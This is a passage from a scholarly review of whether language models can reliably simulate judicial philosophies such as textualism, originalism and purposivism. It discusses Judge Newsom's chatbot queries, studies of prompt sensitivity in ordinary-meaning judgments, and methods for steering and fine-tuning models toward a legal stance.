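Originalism is also better documented than realism. It has a long public record of particular votes and a political reputation, whereas realism has no standard answer on aiding and abetting. Finally, GPT-4o received a long file of briefs, facts and summarised opinions, while the models in the constitutional cases received little more than a question. A single word such as "originalism" may have much more influence when the prompt contains almost nothing else.

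An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Suppose the 1889 constitution of an invented state promises every child "a common school education", which then meant the first eight grades, and a district closes its only high school. An originalist would rule for the district and a living constitutionalist for the pupils. A researcher would run each version of the case many times, with and without the originalist prompt.

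| What the researcher changes | Result if that feature explains the difference |
|---|---|
| A famous case or the invented one | The prompt changes votes only in the famous case |
| No precedent, or a clear one for the pupils | The prompt changes votes only without the precedent |
| The name "originalism", or the same method described without a name | Only the name changes votes |
| The question alone, or a full set of briefs | The prompt changes votes only when the file is short |

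The same case could test whether the stance lasts. After the model rules for the district, the researcher could produce records showing that common schools in 1889 often taught older pupils, which is evidence an originalist should take seriously. In other runs, the researcher could reply that nobody can find work without a high school diploma, or just ask the model to think again. Neither reply should move an originalist. The researcher should also present each argument in a fresh prompt, as *Who Flips?* (2026) does to test counterarguments without the social pressure of a conversation. A model that applies originalism would change its vote mainly in response to the school records, both in conversation and in fresh prompts.

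## Whether models can carry out a school's own method

Textualism requires a judge to find the ordinary meaning of a statute's words and then accept it. A model can vote as a textualist would without doing either. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of textualist judges and scholars regard ordinary meaning as partly a question of fact. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested during oral argument that the most useful way to settle it would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. A simulated textualist can therefore be wrong about how people understand a word, and voting records don't reveal that error.

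### A trampoline and a pointed gun

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, calls ordinary meaning the foundational rule for reading legal texts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), his court had to decide whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered the allegedly careless installation of an in-ground trampoline. The majority decided the case without defining the word. In a separate opinion, Newsom wrote that on "a lark" he had told a clerk to ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualifies. The answer from both ChatGPT and Google's Bard was yes, which matched Newsom's own impression.

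A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court considered a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence when a victim is "physically restrained". This time Newsom asked three chatbots his question, ten times each. The 30 definitions differed in wording but consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Read strictly, they exclude a robber who only points a gun, but the court held that the longer sentence applied.

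Newsom mainly argues that because the models have trained on an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, their predictions should reflect how ordinary people use words. He adds that a judge can publish the question and the full answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. The models are also far cheaper to use than surveys.

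In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Engel and McAdams made the approach more systematic. They asked GPT which objects count as a "vehicle", an old puzzle in legal theory, and ran each query 100 times to get a distribution of answers.

Such a distribution describes one model's outputs, which may vary much less than people's opinions. If 75 of 100 people would call a skateboard a vehicle, a model that had learned this perfectly could still answer "yes" all 100 times, because yes is the better answer. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, found a similar pattern in 180 real disputes about legal wording. He put each yes-or-no question to a model 100 times at each of nine temperature settings. Even at the highest setting, the model repeated its usual answer in more than 95% of runs. Asking models directly for probabilities gave a far more accurate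 picture of how readers divided. Someone who wants a simulated textualist to take Roberts's poll should therefore ask the model what share of readers would say yes.

### Nine ways to ask one question

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, put Newsom's two *Snell* questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer. They traced the reversal to small accidents of phrasing, which a judge would hardly notice, in the model's first reply. That reply becomes part of the text the model continues when it answers the second question. If its definition of landscaping ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it, but if the definition contained "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude it.

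They found the same fragility in an example from *Generative Interpretation* (2024), an article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman that influenced Newsom. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition, and filed again several years later. When asked which filing counted, Arbel and Hoffman's model gave "second" a probability of about 95% and "first" less than 1%. In a later version of the same model, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". That result reversed when the model's answer began with "the date of the" instead of "the", which made "second" five times as likely as "first".

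Grimmelman and colleagues chose these examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 138 insurance claims that each depended on the meaning of a term, such as whether a GPS system in a car is an "accessory". About 30 native speakers of English had already judged each claim. The researchers put every claim to 15 models in nine forms. The simplest form asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". Others put "no" before "yes", offered lettered options, or asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a claim produced the same judgment in every form.

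That figure makes the models look worse than a judge would usually find them. Few judges would ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that someone is not covered, and people also have trouble with double negatives. Four of the nine forms produced two-thirds of the minority answers. But even without those four, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items.

The table gives results for the instruction-tuned versions of five models and for GPT-4. The last column shows how well each model predicted the majority human view with the question form that worked best for it and a cut-off that the researchers chose using the human answers, so the figures in that column are optimistic.

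| Model | Claims with the same answer in at least 7 of 9 forms | Accuracy in predicting the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | 71% | 60% |
| Llama 8B | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 70B | 58% | 79% |
| Ministral 8B | 36% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22% | 64% |

A consistent answer is weak evidence that a model has found the ordinary meaning. Gemma was more consistent than the largest Llama model, yet it predicted people's views no better than a program that always answered "covered", which would score 61% in the last column. When asked the simplest question, Gemma answered "covered" for 131 of the 138 claims.

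GPT-4 made some large errors too. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage caused by a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 overwhelmingly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did, perhaps because paint is not water.

Most of these models had received little training beyond prediction and instruction tuning. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument depends on what a model learns from its training text. In a follow-up they describe, a newer model, GPT-5, was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but it still did not match people's judgments well.

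Reasoning does not eliminate fragility either. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on constitutional arguments. The models labelled fewer than 70% of items correctly across 196,000 evaluations, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments heavily influenced their answers.

### What the chatbot is reporting

Sensitivity to rewording is the easier objection to answer, because models can become more stable. Grimmelmann and colleagues also raise an "epistemic gap", meaning that a perfectly repeatable method can measure the wrong thing. A flawless survey asking breakfast-cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun would reveal nothing about the sun.

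Waldon and colleagues apply this to Newsom's argument about training data. They deny that the training text is a natural sample of everyday language, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about usage, and that a chatbot can accurately summarise the text it trained on. Purushothama and colleagues think that a model asked about "landscaping" probably draws more on writing about words, such as dictionaries and online language forums, than on how people use them. If so, Newsom was again consulting something like a dictionary, and nobody can trace where its entries came from.

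Proponents have a reasonable reply to some of this. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) responds to Jonathan Choi, who had a model paraphrase each of five contract scenarios 2,000 times and found that the answers varied considerably across the paraphrases. It objects that Choi reports the spread of the answers but not "how often the bottom-line verdict flips". The probability a model assigns to an answer can fall from 95% to 70% without changing who wins. The paper also argues that courts can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to distrust the model.

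The first point is a fair criticism of Choi, but Purushothama and colleagues recorded verdicts, and many of them flipped. Belinda's claim counts against the second point, because GPT-4 strongly favoured an answer that most people didn't share. A court that trusted the model's probabilities would have had no warning of that disagreement.

Models reproduce some broad patterns in how people judge legal questions. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that they matched laypeople's formalism about contracts and their tendency to judge carelessness more by social norms than by economics, although the models often exaggerated or understated the effects. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models tended to agree with people, but their answers were more uniform and appeared more favourable to governments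 and corporations. Such a lean would be hard to detect in a simulated textualist, because the model would present it as the ordinary reader's understanding of the text.

### Canons, readers and courts

Real textualists also misjudge ordinary readers, so a simulated textualist should be compared with them as well as with a survey. Martínez provides data for this comparison on 180 disputes. In each, a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning and had relied on one canon or other interpretive tool when another supported the opposite reading. Martínez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 laypeople how they read the words. On average, 75% to 80% of respondents chose the same reading, and the courts had chosen the majority's reading in about 80% of the disputes.

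Some canons matched readers' interpretations better than others. *Expressio unius*, which infers that anything left off a list is excluded, matched them well. So did the canon that gives listed words related meanings, which Ginsburg used in *Yates*. The other canon she used there, which narrows a general term at the end of a list, matched them only inconsistently. A simulated textualist that treated these two canons as equally good evidence of ordinary meaning would repeat a mistake that real judges make.

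Martínez also gave the disputes to models. GPT-4 chose the laypeople's majority reading in 140 of the 180, or 78%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 chose the lawyers' majority reading equally often. GPT-4 did not differ significantly from the courts. Memory of the cases does not seem to explain GPT-4's results, since the model usually could not name the case and did about as well when it couldn't.

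Predicting other people's readings was a harder test. GPT-4 predicted the lay majority's reading correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% for laypeople and 56.0% for lawyers. Lawyers predicted other lawyers' readings better than the best model did (73.0% against 70.4%). Textualists disagree about whether the relevant reader is an ordinary person or a well-informed one. Those who choose the ordinary person, as Barrett does, need to predict how laypeople read a text, and GPT-4 did this better than the average lawyer.

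When Martínez left out disputes without a clear lay majority, GPT-4's agreement rose to 83%, the same figure Purushothama and colleagues report for their insurance claims. They consider one error in six cases too many for a tool that judges might rely on, whereas Martínez concludes that the models do about as well as courts. A judge deciding whether to trust a chatbot has good reason to take the stricter view, but the courts' record is the more relevant standard for simulating a textualist judge.

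A model can be as good a textualist as the average judge and still often disagree with that judge, though. Suppose the judge and the model each find the majority reading in 80% of disputes, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in 64% of disputes and both wrong in 4%, so they will reach the same reading in only 68%, and the model will mispredict the judge in the other 32%.

In the experiment, the models answered a question about the text without a stance prompt telling them to be textualists or any instruction to choose between canons, so the results describe their default reading. Martínez also selected cases where the judge had called the meaning plain, and agreement could be lower where a court admits that the text is ambiguous.

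A model may cite a canon in a simulated opinion without relying on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found a gap between naming a legal authority and depending on it, including in Supreme Court cases. A model trained for legal reasoning depended on authority no more than the general-purpose models did overall. Martínez leaves open the possibility that human judges do something similar, reading the text by intuition and adding the canon afterwards.

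### Deciding by purpose

A purposivist has to identify a statute's goal, weigh the legislative history as evidence of it, and decide what to do when the goal and the words conflict. Very few studies appear to test directly whether models can do any of this. Most related studies test whether a model can recognise an argument from purpose in someone else's opinion.

Ringe's benchmark of German constitutional decisions divides the work into three steps: identifying the competing readings of a provision, finding the sentences that argue for one of them, and classifying the argument. The instructions for recognising arguments from the legislature's intent confine the model to the third step, so it never has to work out what the legislature wanted.

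*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a study of Czech courts, uses one label for all arguments from the lawmaker's intent, whether they draw on explanatory memoranda and parliamentary debates or simply assume a rational lawmaker. These are quite different to a purposivist, because the documents are evidence of what the legislature wanted, while the assumption resembles Hart and Sacks's presumption that it wanted something reasonable. A model that found a purpose in the record would get the same label as one that made up a sensible purpose.

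Engel and McAdams came closer to a real test. They told GPT that the rule containing "vehicle" served a particular purpose and checked whether its answers changed. But they supplied the purpose, so GPT did not have to find it or weigh conflicting evidence about it.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using models to revive research on theories such as William Eskridge's, in which courts interpret statutes in light of the present social, political and legal context. Earlier researchers found it hard to vary the conditions of interpretation across many cases, but this is easy with a model. Researchers would first need to test whether the model can follow Eskridge's theory, because otherwise the experiments would not be informative about it. They would also have to specify in the prompt whether "purpose" means the enacting legislature's goal or one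 adapted to the present.

*Deleon* would make a good test of all three steps. A purposivist would ask why the guidelines punish restraint more severely. A pointed gun has much the same effect as a rope if the reason is that a restrained victim can't escape or call for help, but not if the reason is that tying people up injures them. A researcher could add a drafters' report supporting one reason or the other and see whether the purposivist's vote changes while the textualist's mostly stays the same. Adding two conflicting reports would test how the model weighs evidence. Changing the phrase to "tied up with rope" would test how it handles a conflict between purpose and text. Few purposivists would stretch those words to cover a gun, so a model that did would be simulating the textualists' caricature of a purposivist.

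### Noise or disagreement

GPT-4's answers about insurance claims vary with the form of the question about as much as people's answers vary from person to person. Across the 138 claims, two randomly chosen question forms produced opposite answers about 31% of the time. Two randomly chosen readers would disagree 37.5% of the time if 75% of readers agreed about a dispute, and 32% of the time if 80% agreed.

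But the textualists who disagreed in *Bostock* gave reasons that their school recognises, and each would probably have voted the same way if the clerk had listed the parties in reverse order. No such reason explains a model's reading that changes with the order of "yes" and "no". This inconsistency would undermine any single vote the model cast as a textualist, and could make two identical simulated textualists appear to belong to different branches of the school.

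Researchers can reduce this noise by asking the same question in several forms and combining the answers, and GPT-5's results suggest that newer models have less of it. Consistent misreading, as in Belinda's case, would remain. Misreading at the rate Martínez found does not disqualify a simulated textualist, because courts misread about as often. But the errors would count as disagreement within the school only if they followed a recognisable version of textualism, such as reading a phrase word by word instead of as a whole, and none of these studies tested for that.

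A researcher who mainly wants to test the stance can tell the model how ordinary readers understand the text. The prompt could state that only 17% of readers think Belinda's policy covers the paint, and ask the model to decide as a textualist who defers to ordinary readers. If the model still rules for Belinda, a mistake about ordinary meaning can't be the explanation.

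## Why models return to a default and what makes them easier to steer

A model can correctly describe how ordinary readers understand a text, be instructed to follow that understanding, and still give its usual ruling. Several explanations are possible, each leading to a different prediction, and more than one may be true of the same model.

| Possible cause of the default | What should happen if it is right |
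|---|---|
| The model remembers how the case came out | It resists steering in famous cases but follows the stance in invented ones |
| Its training text repeats the official account of judging | It decides as a formalist whichever company built it, and a realist prompt changes only its reasons |
| Instruction tuning has narrowed the views it expresses | It becomes harder to steer as tuning goes on, in law and elsewhere |
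| The role of judge carries norms of neutrality | The same stance prompt works better when the model has another role |
| Its training text portrays minority positions as stereotypes | It imitates familiar kinds of judge and turns unusual ones into the nearest familiar kind |

### Memory and the official story

Memory of the outcome probably explains much of the default in famous cases. Without a judge's profile, the models that Zheng and colleagues tested gave the Supreme Court's actual answer about nine times in ten. But memory can't explain the war-crimes appeal, because GPT-4o upheld the conviction under every philosophy, while the real court overturned it.

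*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models were more accurate on European court decisions they could have seen in training than on later ones. This suggests that memory played a limited role but doesn't rule it out, because only two of the models had published training cut-offs early enough for every 2025 decision to be new to them.

Researchers can also reduce the influence of memory. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* asked models to forecast events that had already happened, using only earlier information. For Qwen3.5-35B, 5.2% of the reasoning behind its forecasts, weighted by influence, still relied on later information. Having the model review its own reasoning cut this to 1.6%, and its forecasts were almost as good as before. The questions covered general world events, and a Supreme Court ruling that a model knows well may be harder to set aside.

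Posner and Saran suggest instead that their results arose because GPT-4o has absorbed the "official story" of judging, in which the law consists of clear rules and judges have little discretion. Scholars know better, but their view is "drowned out by the syllabus of a junior-high civics course". The model's realist opinion in the general's appeal fits this account, because it used policy only to explain why the existing law was good.

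The car-accident study fits less well, since GPT-4o sometimes chose Nebraska law partly because Nebraska had no cap on damages. GPT-4o could also predict that two of Fuller's fictional judges would depart from the law, so it had learned something about that kind of judge in training. Xu and colleagues came closest to a direct test by linking models' answers on 32 Supreme Court cases to the leanings of their training text. But they measured whether documents supported particular rulings, not how the documents described judging. Someone could count formalist and realist accounts of judging in an open collection such as Dolma, then check whether a model trained on a different mixture had a different default.

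### What tuning does to a model's range

Dierking and colleagues have the clearest evidence that tuning can produce both a default and resistance to steering. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. With plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also stopped following explicit instructions to take the other side, even on subjects left out of the training, such as work and family.

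In reward-based tuning, a slight preference can have a large effect. The training makes highly rated answers more likely but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let Δ be the extra reward for answers from one perspective, and let β be a number that grows as the penalty weakens. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of the favoured perspective by e^(βΔ).

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a textualist or a purposivist answer, and raters score the textualist ones 0.1 higher. With β at 10, the textualist share rises to 73%. With β at 50, it rises to 99.3%, even though the raters only slightly preferred the textualist answers.

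Commercial tuning mixes many objectives, so its effects should be less extreme. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model received a task description and some examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and predicted the next answer. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The tuned models could still use examples to show what they knew, but they were worse at using them to depart from their usual predictions, which a stance prompt requires them to do.

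Tuned models also give less varied answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model. Averaged over 15 tasks, the finished reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the finished instruction-following version kept 34%. On prompts about contested topics, the reasoning version kept 22%. Turning off its written reasoning did not restore the variety. The training data mattered too, since the largest loss came when the model was trained on reasoning from only two other models.

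A model can produce less varied output and still be steerable. A good simulated textualist should give much the same answer every time and change it only when the stance changes. As models grow, variety may even fall while steerability rises. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, but larger models were easier to steer in a 2024 benchmark described below.

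The tuning explanation remains untested in law. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and tuned models on policy questions, not legal cases. Olmo 3 would suit a legal test because its developers publish a version from each stage of training. Researchers could run the same cases and stance prompts on every version and see at which stages steering fails.

### The judge's role, and judges who don't fit a type

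The closest legal evidence on whether a judge's duty of neutrality causes the default comes from Posner and Saran, who also gave GPT-4o roles other than judge. If the judge's role had caused the model's formalism, a different role should have made it less formalist, but GPT-4o followed precedent even more closely as a legal scholar.

The role may instead explain why the model affirmed so often. When asked to answer as a scholar, it disagreed with the trial court much more often when the precedent favoured acquittal. Posner and Saran did not combine a new role with a legal philosophy, so nobody knows whether GPT-4o would reverse if asked to answer as a realist scholar.

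Simulations of ordinary people support the stereotype explanation. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a model that, given a persona with conflicting views, such as support for military spending and a socially liberal identity, turns it into one consistent type. The paper attributes this to training data full of people whose views are consistent, and suggests that its own training method may also have penalised contradiction too heavily. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that a model refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant on the grounds that the combination was contradictory.

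Models could treat a liberal textualist the same way, or the "textualist-pragmatist" judges whom Gluck and Posner interviewed, though this is also untested in law. The people who write the prompts can introduce the stereotype themselves. For example, the moot-court profile of Kagan left out her textualism.

### Describing the stance in more detail

The simplest way to steer a model is a persona prompt. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) presents an early benchmark for such prompts. The researchers put one or more statements of principle in the system prompt, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", then asked whether the model would say other statements about the same trait. They steered six models in both directions on 32 traits and views.

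Their index measures how far the answers move towards the requested end of the scale, as a share of the whole scale. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time. If a statement in favour of agreeableness raises the rate to 90%, the index is roughly 0.1. If a statement against agreeableness lowers it to 30%, the index is roughly 0.5.

With one statement, the average index for Llama 3 8B was 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. For Granite 7B, it was 0.05 and 0.16. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models resist steering, and resist it more in one direction than the other. But some of this difference comes from the starting point. The agreeable model in the example could rise by at most 0.2 but fall by 0.8, so it covered half of the available distance in one direction and about five-eighths in the other. A model that already leans towards textualism would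 likewise have little room to become more textualist, so a small index would not prove that it had ignored the prompt.

Newer models still differ widely in how easily they can be steered. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) steered models towards government power or individual rights in English, Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B moved a long way in all three languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in some. A stance prompt that fails with one model may therefore work with another.

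A longer profile often works better than a label. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) had models predict what different groups would find offensive. Naming the group usually worked better than giving no persona, and describing its values worked better still, about as well as a prompt optimised for each model and group. In law, Zheng and colleagues used a profile of fourteen scores, which made predicted votes more accurate, but most dissents were still predicted incorrectly.

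A legal profile can also describe what the judge does. The moot-court prompt in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* instructs the model to reveal its philosophy by pressing lawyers on implications, factual assumptions and readings of the text, rather than summarising it. This is useful for playing the part, but it doesn't specify which reading a textualist should accept. Coan and Surden's long description of originalism came closer, because it specified when to treat a meaning as settled and what to do otherwise.

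### Scoring the answers before choosing one

Another approach is to have the model score the possible responses and let software choose among them. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steerable Pluralism* with a method they call few-shot comparative regression. The user sets a target score between 0 and 1 for each attribute, such as care or respect for authority. For each attribute, the model receives a definition, five similar examples with their scores, and all the possible responses together. It writes a reason and a score for every response. The software then picks the response whose scores are closest to the targets. In the more accurate version, the scoring is repeated five times and the software uses the average scores.

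Suppose the target scores for a simulated judge are 0.9 for reliance on text and 0.2 for concern with consequences. An opinion for the town that scores 0.8 and 0.1 is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, from the target. An opinion for the shop that scores 0.4 and 0.7 is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, from it. The simulated judge rules for the town because that opinion is closer to the target.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One contains moral questions, with responses scored on six values, including fairness and loyalty. The other contains ordinary requests to a chatbot, with responses scored on five qualities, including correctness and length. They compared the method with a prompt that described the target in words and let the model choose. Picking at random would score about 50%.

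| Model and dataset | Described target, model chooses | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, moral questions | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 70B, moral questions | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3B, chatbot requests | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 70B, chatbot requests | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The best result, 68.4%, is for qualities such as length and correctness. On moral values, which are closer to a judicial philosophy, the larger model barely improved on the smaller one. But the scoring method did make models less likely to return to their default. Models that chose for themselves did badly when the target called for low scores on everything, because they tend to prefer high-scoring responses. The scoring method did about equally well at both extremes. Adding examples to the ordinary prompt didn't help as much, so the examples alone don't explain the gain.

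This approach might suit law because current models recognise a stance about as well as law-trained students do. But it needs a draft opinion for each side, and it works only if the drafts differ in how well they fit the school being simulated. In *Bostock*, Gorsuch's and Alito's opinions would both score high on textualism, so small scoring errors would determine the choice between them.

### Training a model to follow a perspective

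Zhang and colleagues compared prompting with several kinds of training on two tasks. The first was to determine whether a moral perspective supports an action, opposes it or does neither. For example, the perspective might be the right to life and the action stealing food to feed orphans. The second was to predict a group's most common survey answer. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, except those for GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

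| Method | Moral perspectives | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to reason first | 76.5% | 66.3% |
| Told to reason first | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Fine-tuned on people's reasons and answers | 78.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on another model's reasons and answers | 76.9% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 72.3% |

During reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning each time. Each attempt scored 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and training made the successful attempts more likely. This method matched the accuracy of the other kinds of fine-tuning with 10–20% of the examples on moral perspectives and 25–30% on survey answers.

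The study does not show how much reasoning helps without training, because it did not test an untrained model that answered without reasoning. In the simulation of the European Parliament, reasoning before voting improved the predictions only slightly.

Fine-tuning on reasons written by another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, did slightly worse than fine-tuning on answers alone. When GPT-4.1 Mini got a question wrong, the researchers gave it the right answer and asked it to justify that answer. Judicial opinions also justify a result already reached, so a model trained on them might have a similar problem. But reasons written by people did improve accuracy, which is some ground for optimism about opinions.

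These methods need many correct answers in the relevant subject. The moral dataset has 218,000 pairs of scenarios and perspectives, while the Supreme Court issues about sixty full opinions a year. Training on the justices' votes would also reward a model for guessing their politics.

Training on a group's own views can have side effects too. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models equally on different groups' opinions and found unequal gains. Its method also kept only each group's most common answer, which removed the disagreement within the group. A textualist model trained this way might learn the majority view among textualists but not the dispute between Gorsuch and Alito.

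Researchers can also steer a model without training it, by changing the numbers it computes as it runs. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that when existing methods steer several values at once, steering meant for one also affects the others. Steering a model towards textualism could therefore easily make it somewhat more conservative too. The paper proposes a correction but has not tested it on legal stances.

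### Restoring what tuning removed

Dierking and colleagues took Llama 3.1 models that could no longer follow the opposing perspective and briefly trained them to recognise which perspective each answer expressed. The models' ability to follow both perspectives on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their trained default. The recognition questions resembled the steering prompts, so some of the improvement may come from practice with similar wording.

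This remedy would be easy to try in law, using pairs of opinions labelled by stance, but it may help less there. In the experiment, models that failed to follow a perspective had usually also failed to recognise it, whereas current models already recognise stances in opinions fairly well. In the general's appeal, GPT-4o also predicted how a natural lawyer would rule but did not then rule that way itself. If most legal failures are like this one, more practice at recognition will not fix them.

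Sorensen and colleagues' spectrum tuning trains a base model to produce a range of answers, using more than 40 sources of varied data, such as individual people's opinions. The model is given a description and a series of examples in random order, and learns to predict each answer from what came before. On new multiple-choice tasks, the tuned model's accuracy matched the base model's in ten of 15 comparisons, was higher in three and lower in two. Spectrum tuning therefore mostly avoids the loss from ordinary tuning, but doesn't make models much more steerable than the base model.

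Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to set how often each perspective appears by default. If p is a perspective's share of the answers after ordinary reward training and q is the share the developer wants, their formula makes the new share proportional to p^(1−α) × q^α, where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it). For example, with an even split as the target and α at 0.5, a textualist share of 95% falls to 81%. A practical version of the method moved models closer to the target in two preliminary tests. A better mixture of default answers would not by itself make a model follow a purposivist prompt, and the researchers leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

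### A method is harder to follow than an opinion

In most of these studies, the description of the perspective nearly determines the answer. Dierking and colleagues told models to prioritise individual autonomy and personal choice, then offered one answer that did so and one that didn't. "Follow the ordinary meaning of the words" does not settle *Yates* in the same way. The model still has to interpret "tangible object", decide how much the neighbouring words matter and apply the right canons. It can adopt the stance fully and still make a mistake at any of these steps.

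Rewarding only the final answer would not reveal such mistakes. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied decisions in organisations and found that, in one area, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's. A legal version of the training could reward correct intermediate steps, such as identifying the competing readings before choosing one, though experts would have to mark them.

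The materials also differ in length. Sorensen and colleagues limited the examples in their steering tests to about 1,000 tokens, while the trial judgments in the general's appeal averaged about 229,000 tokens. A one-line stance prompt might have much less influence when a file that long follows it, and the general benchmarks don't test this.

Steering should also leave the model's unrelated abilities intact, as Wu and Bodhwani ask. For example, a purposivist prompt should change how the model reads the statute, but not how accurately it reports the facts or quotes the precedents.

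### Motives that opinions never state

Posner and Saran did not fine-tune a model on judges' opinions, and one of their reasons applies to any attempt to simulate a realist. The judges in the general's appeal seemed to respond to the defendant's character, but none of them mentioned sympathy in writing, so training on opinions would be unlikely to teach a model to consider it. If fine-tuning did bring the model's rulings closer to the judges', Posner and Saran think the model would more plausibly have learned a statistical link between the type of case and the result.

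A model can learn that sympathetic defendants win more often without any judge saying so, if its training data includes the facts of cases as well as the rulings. That link may be enough for someone who only wants to predict votes. The facts should come from briefs and lower-court records, because judges' own accounts may leave out details that influenced them.

The objection is also weaker for textualism and purposivism, because judges of those schools explain their methods at length. Their opinions may leave out political motives, but a researcher testing the professed method wants the model to leave those out too. Judges also sometimes state their motives outside their opinions. The appellate judges interviewed by Gluck and Posner spoke openly about filling gaps in statutes, and legal realists have written a great deal about what judges do not admit.

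Giving a model the motive may still not be enough, since GPT-4o disregarded sympathy even when told that real judges consider it. Training on examples might work better, but the examples would have to vary the sympathetic facts while keeping the law the same. Spamann and colleagues' experiment with 299 judges provides such data for one appeal, and a model trained on it might learn only how judges treat the general in that case. Teaching a model a realist's habits would take similar experiments on many disputes.
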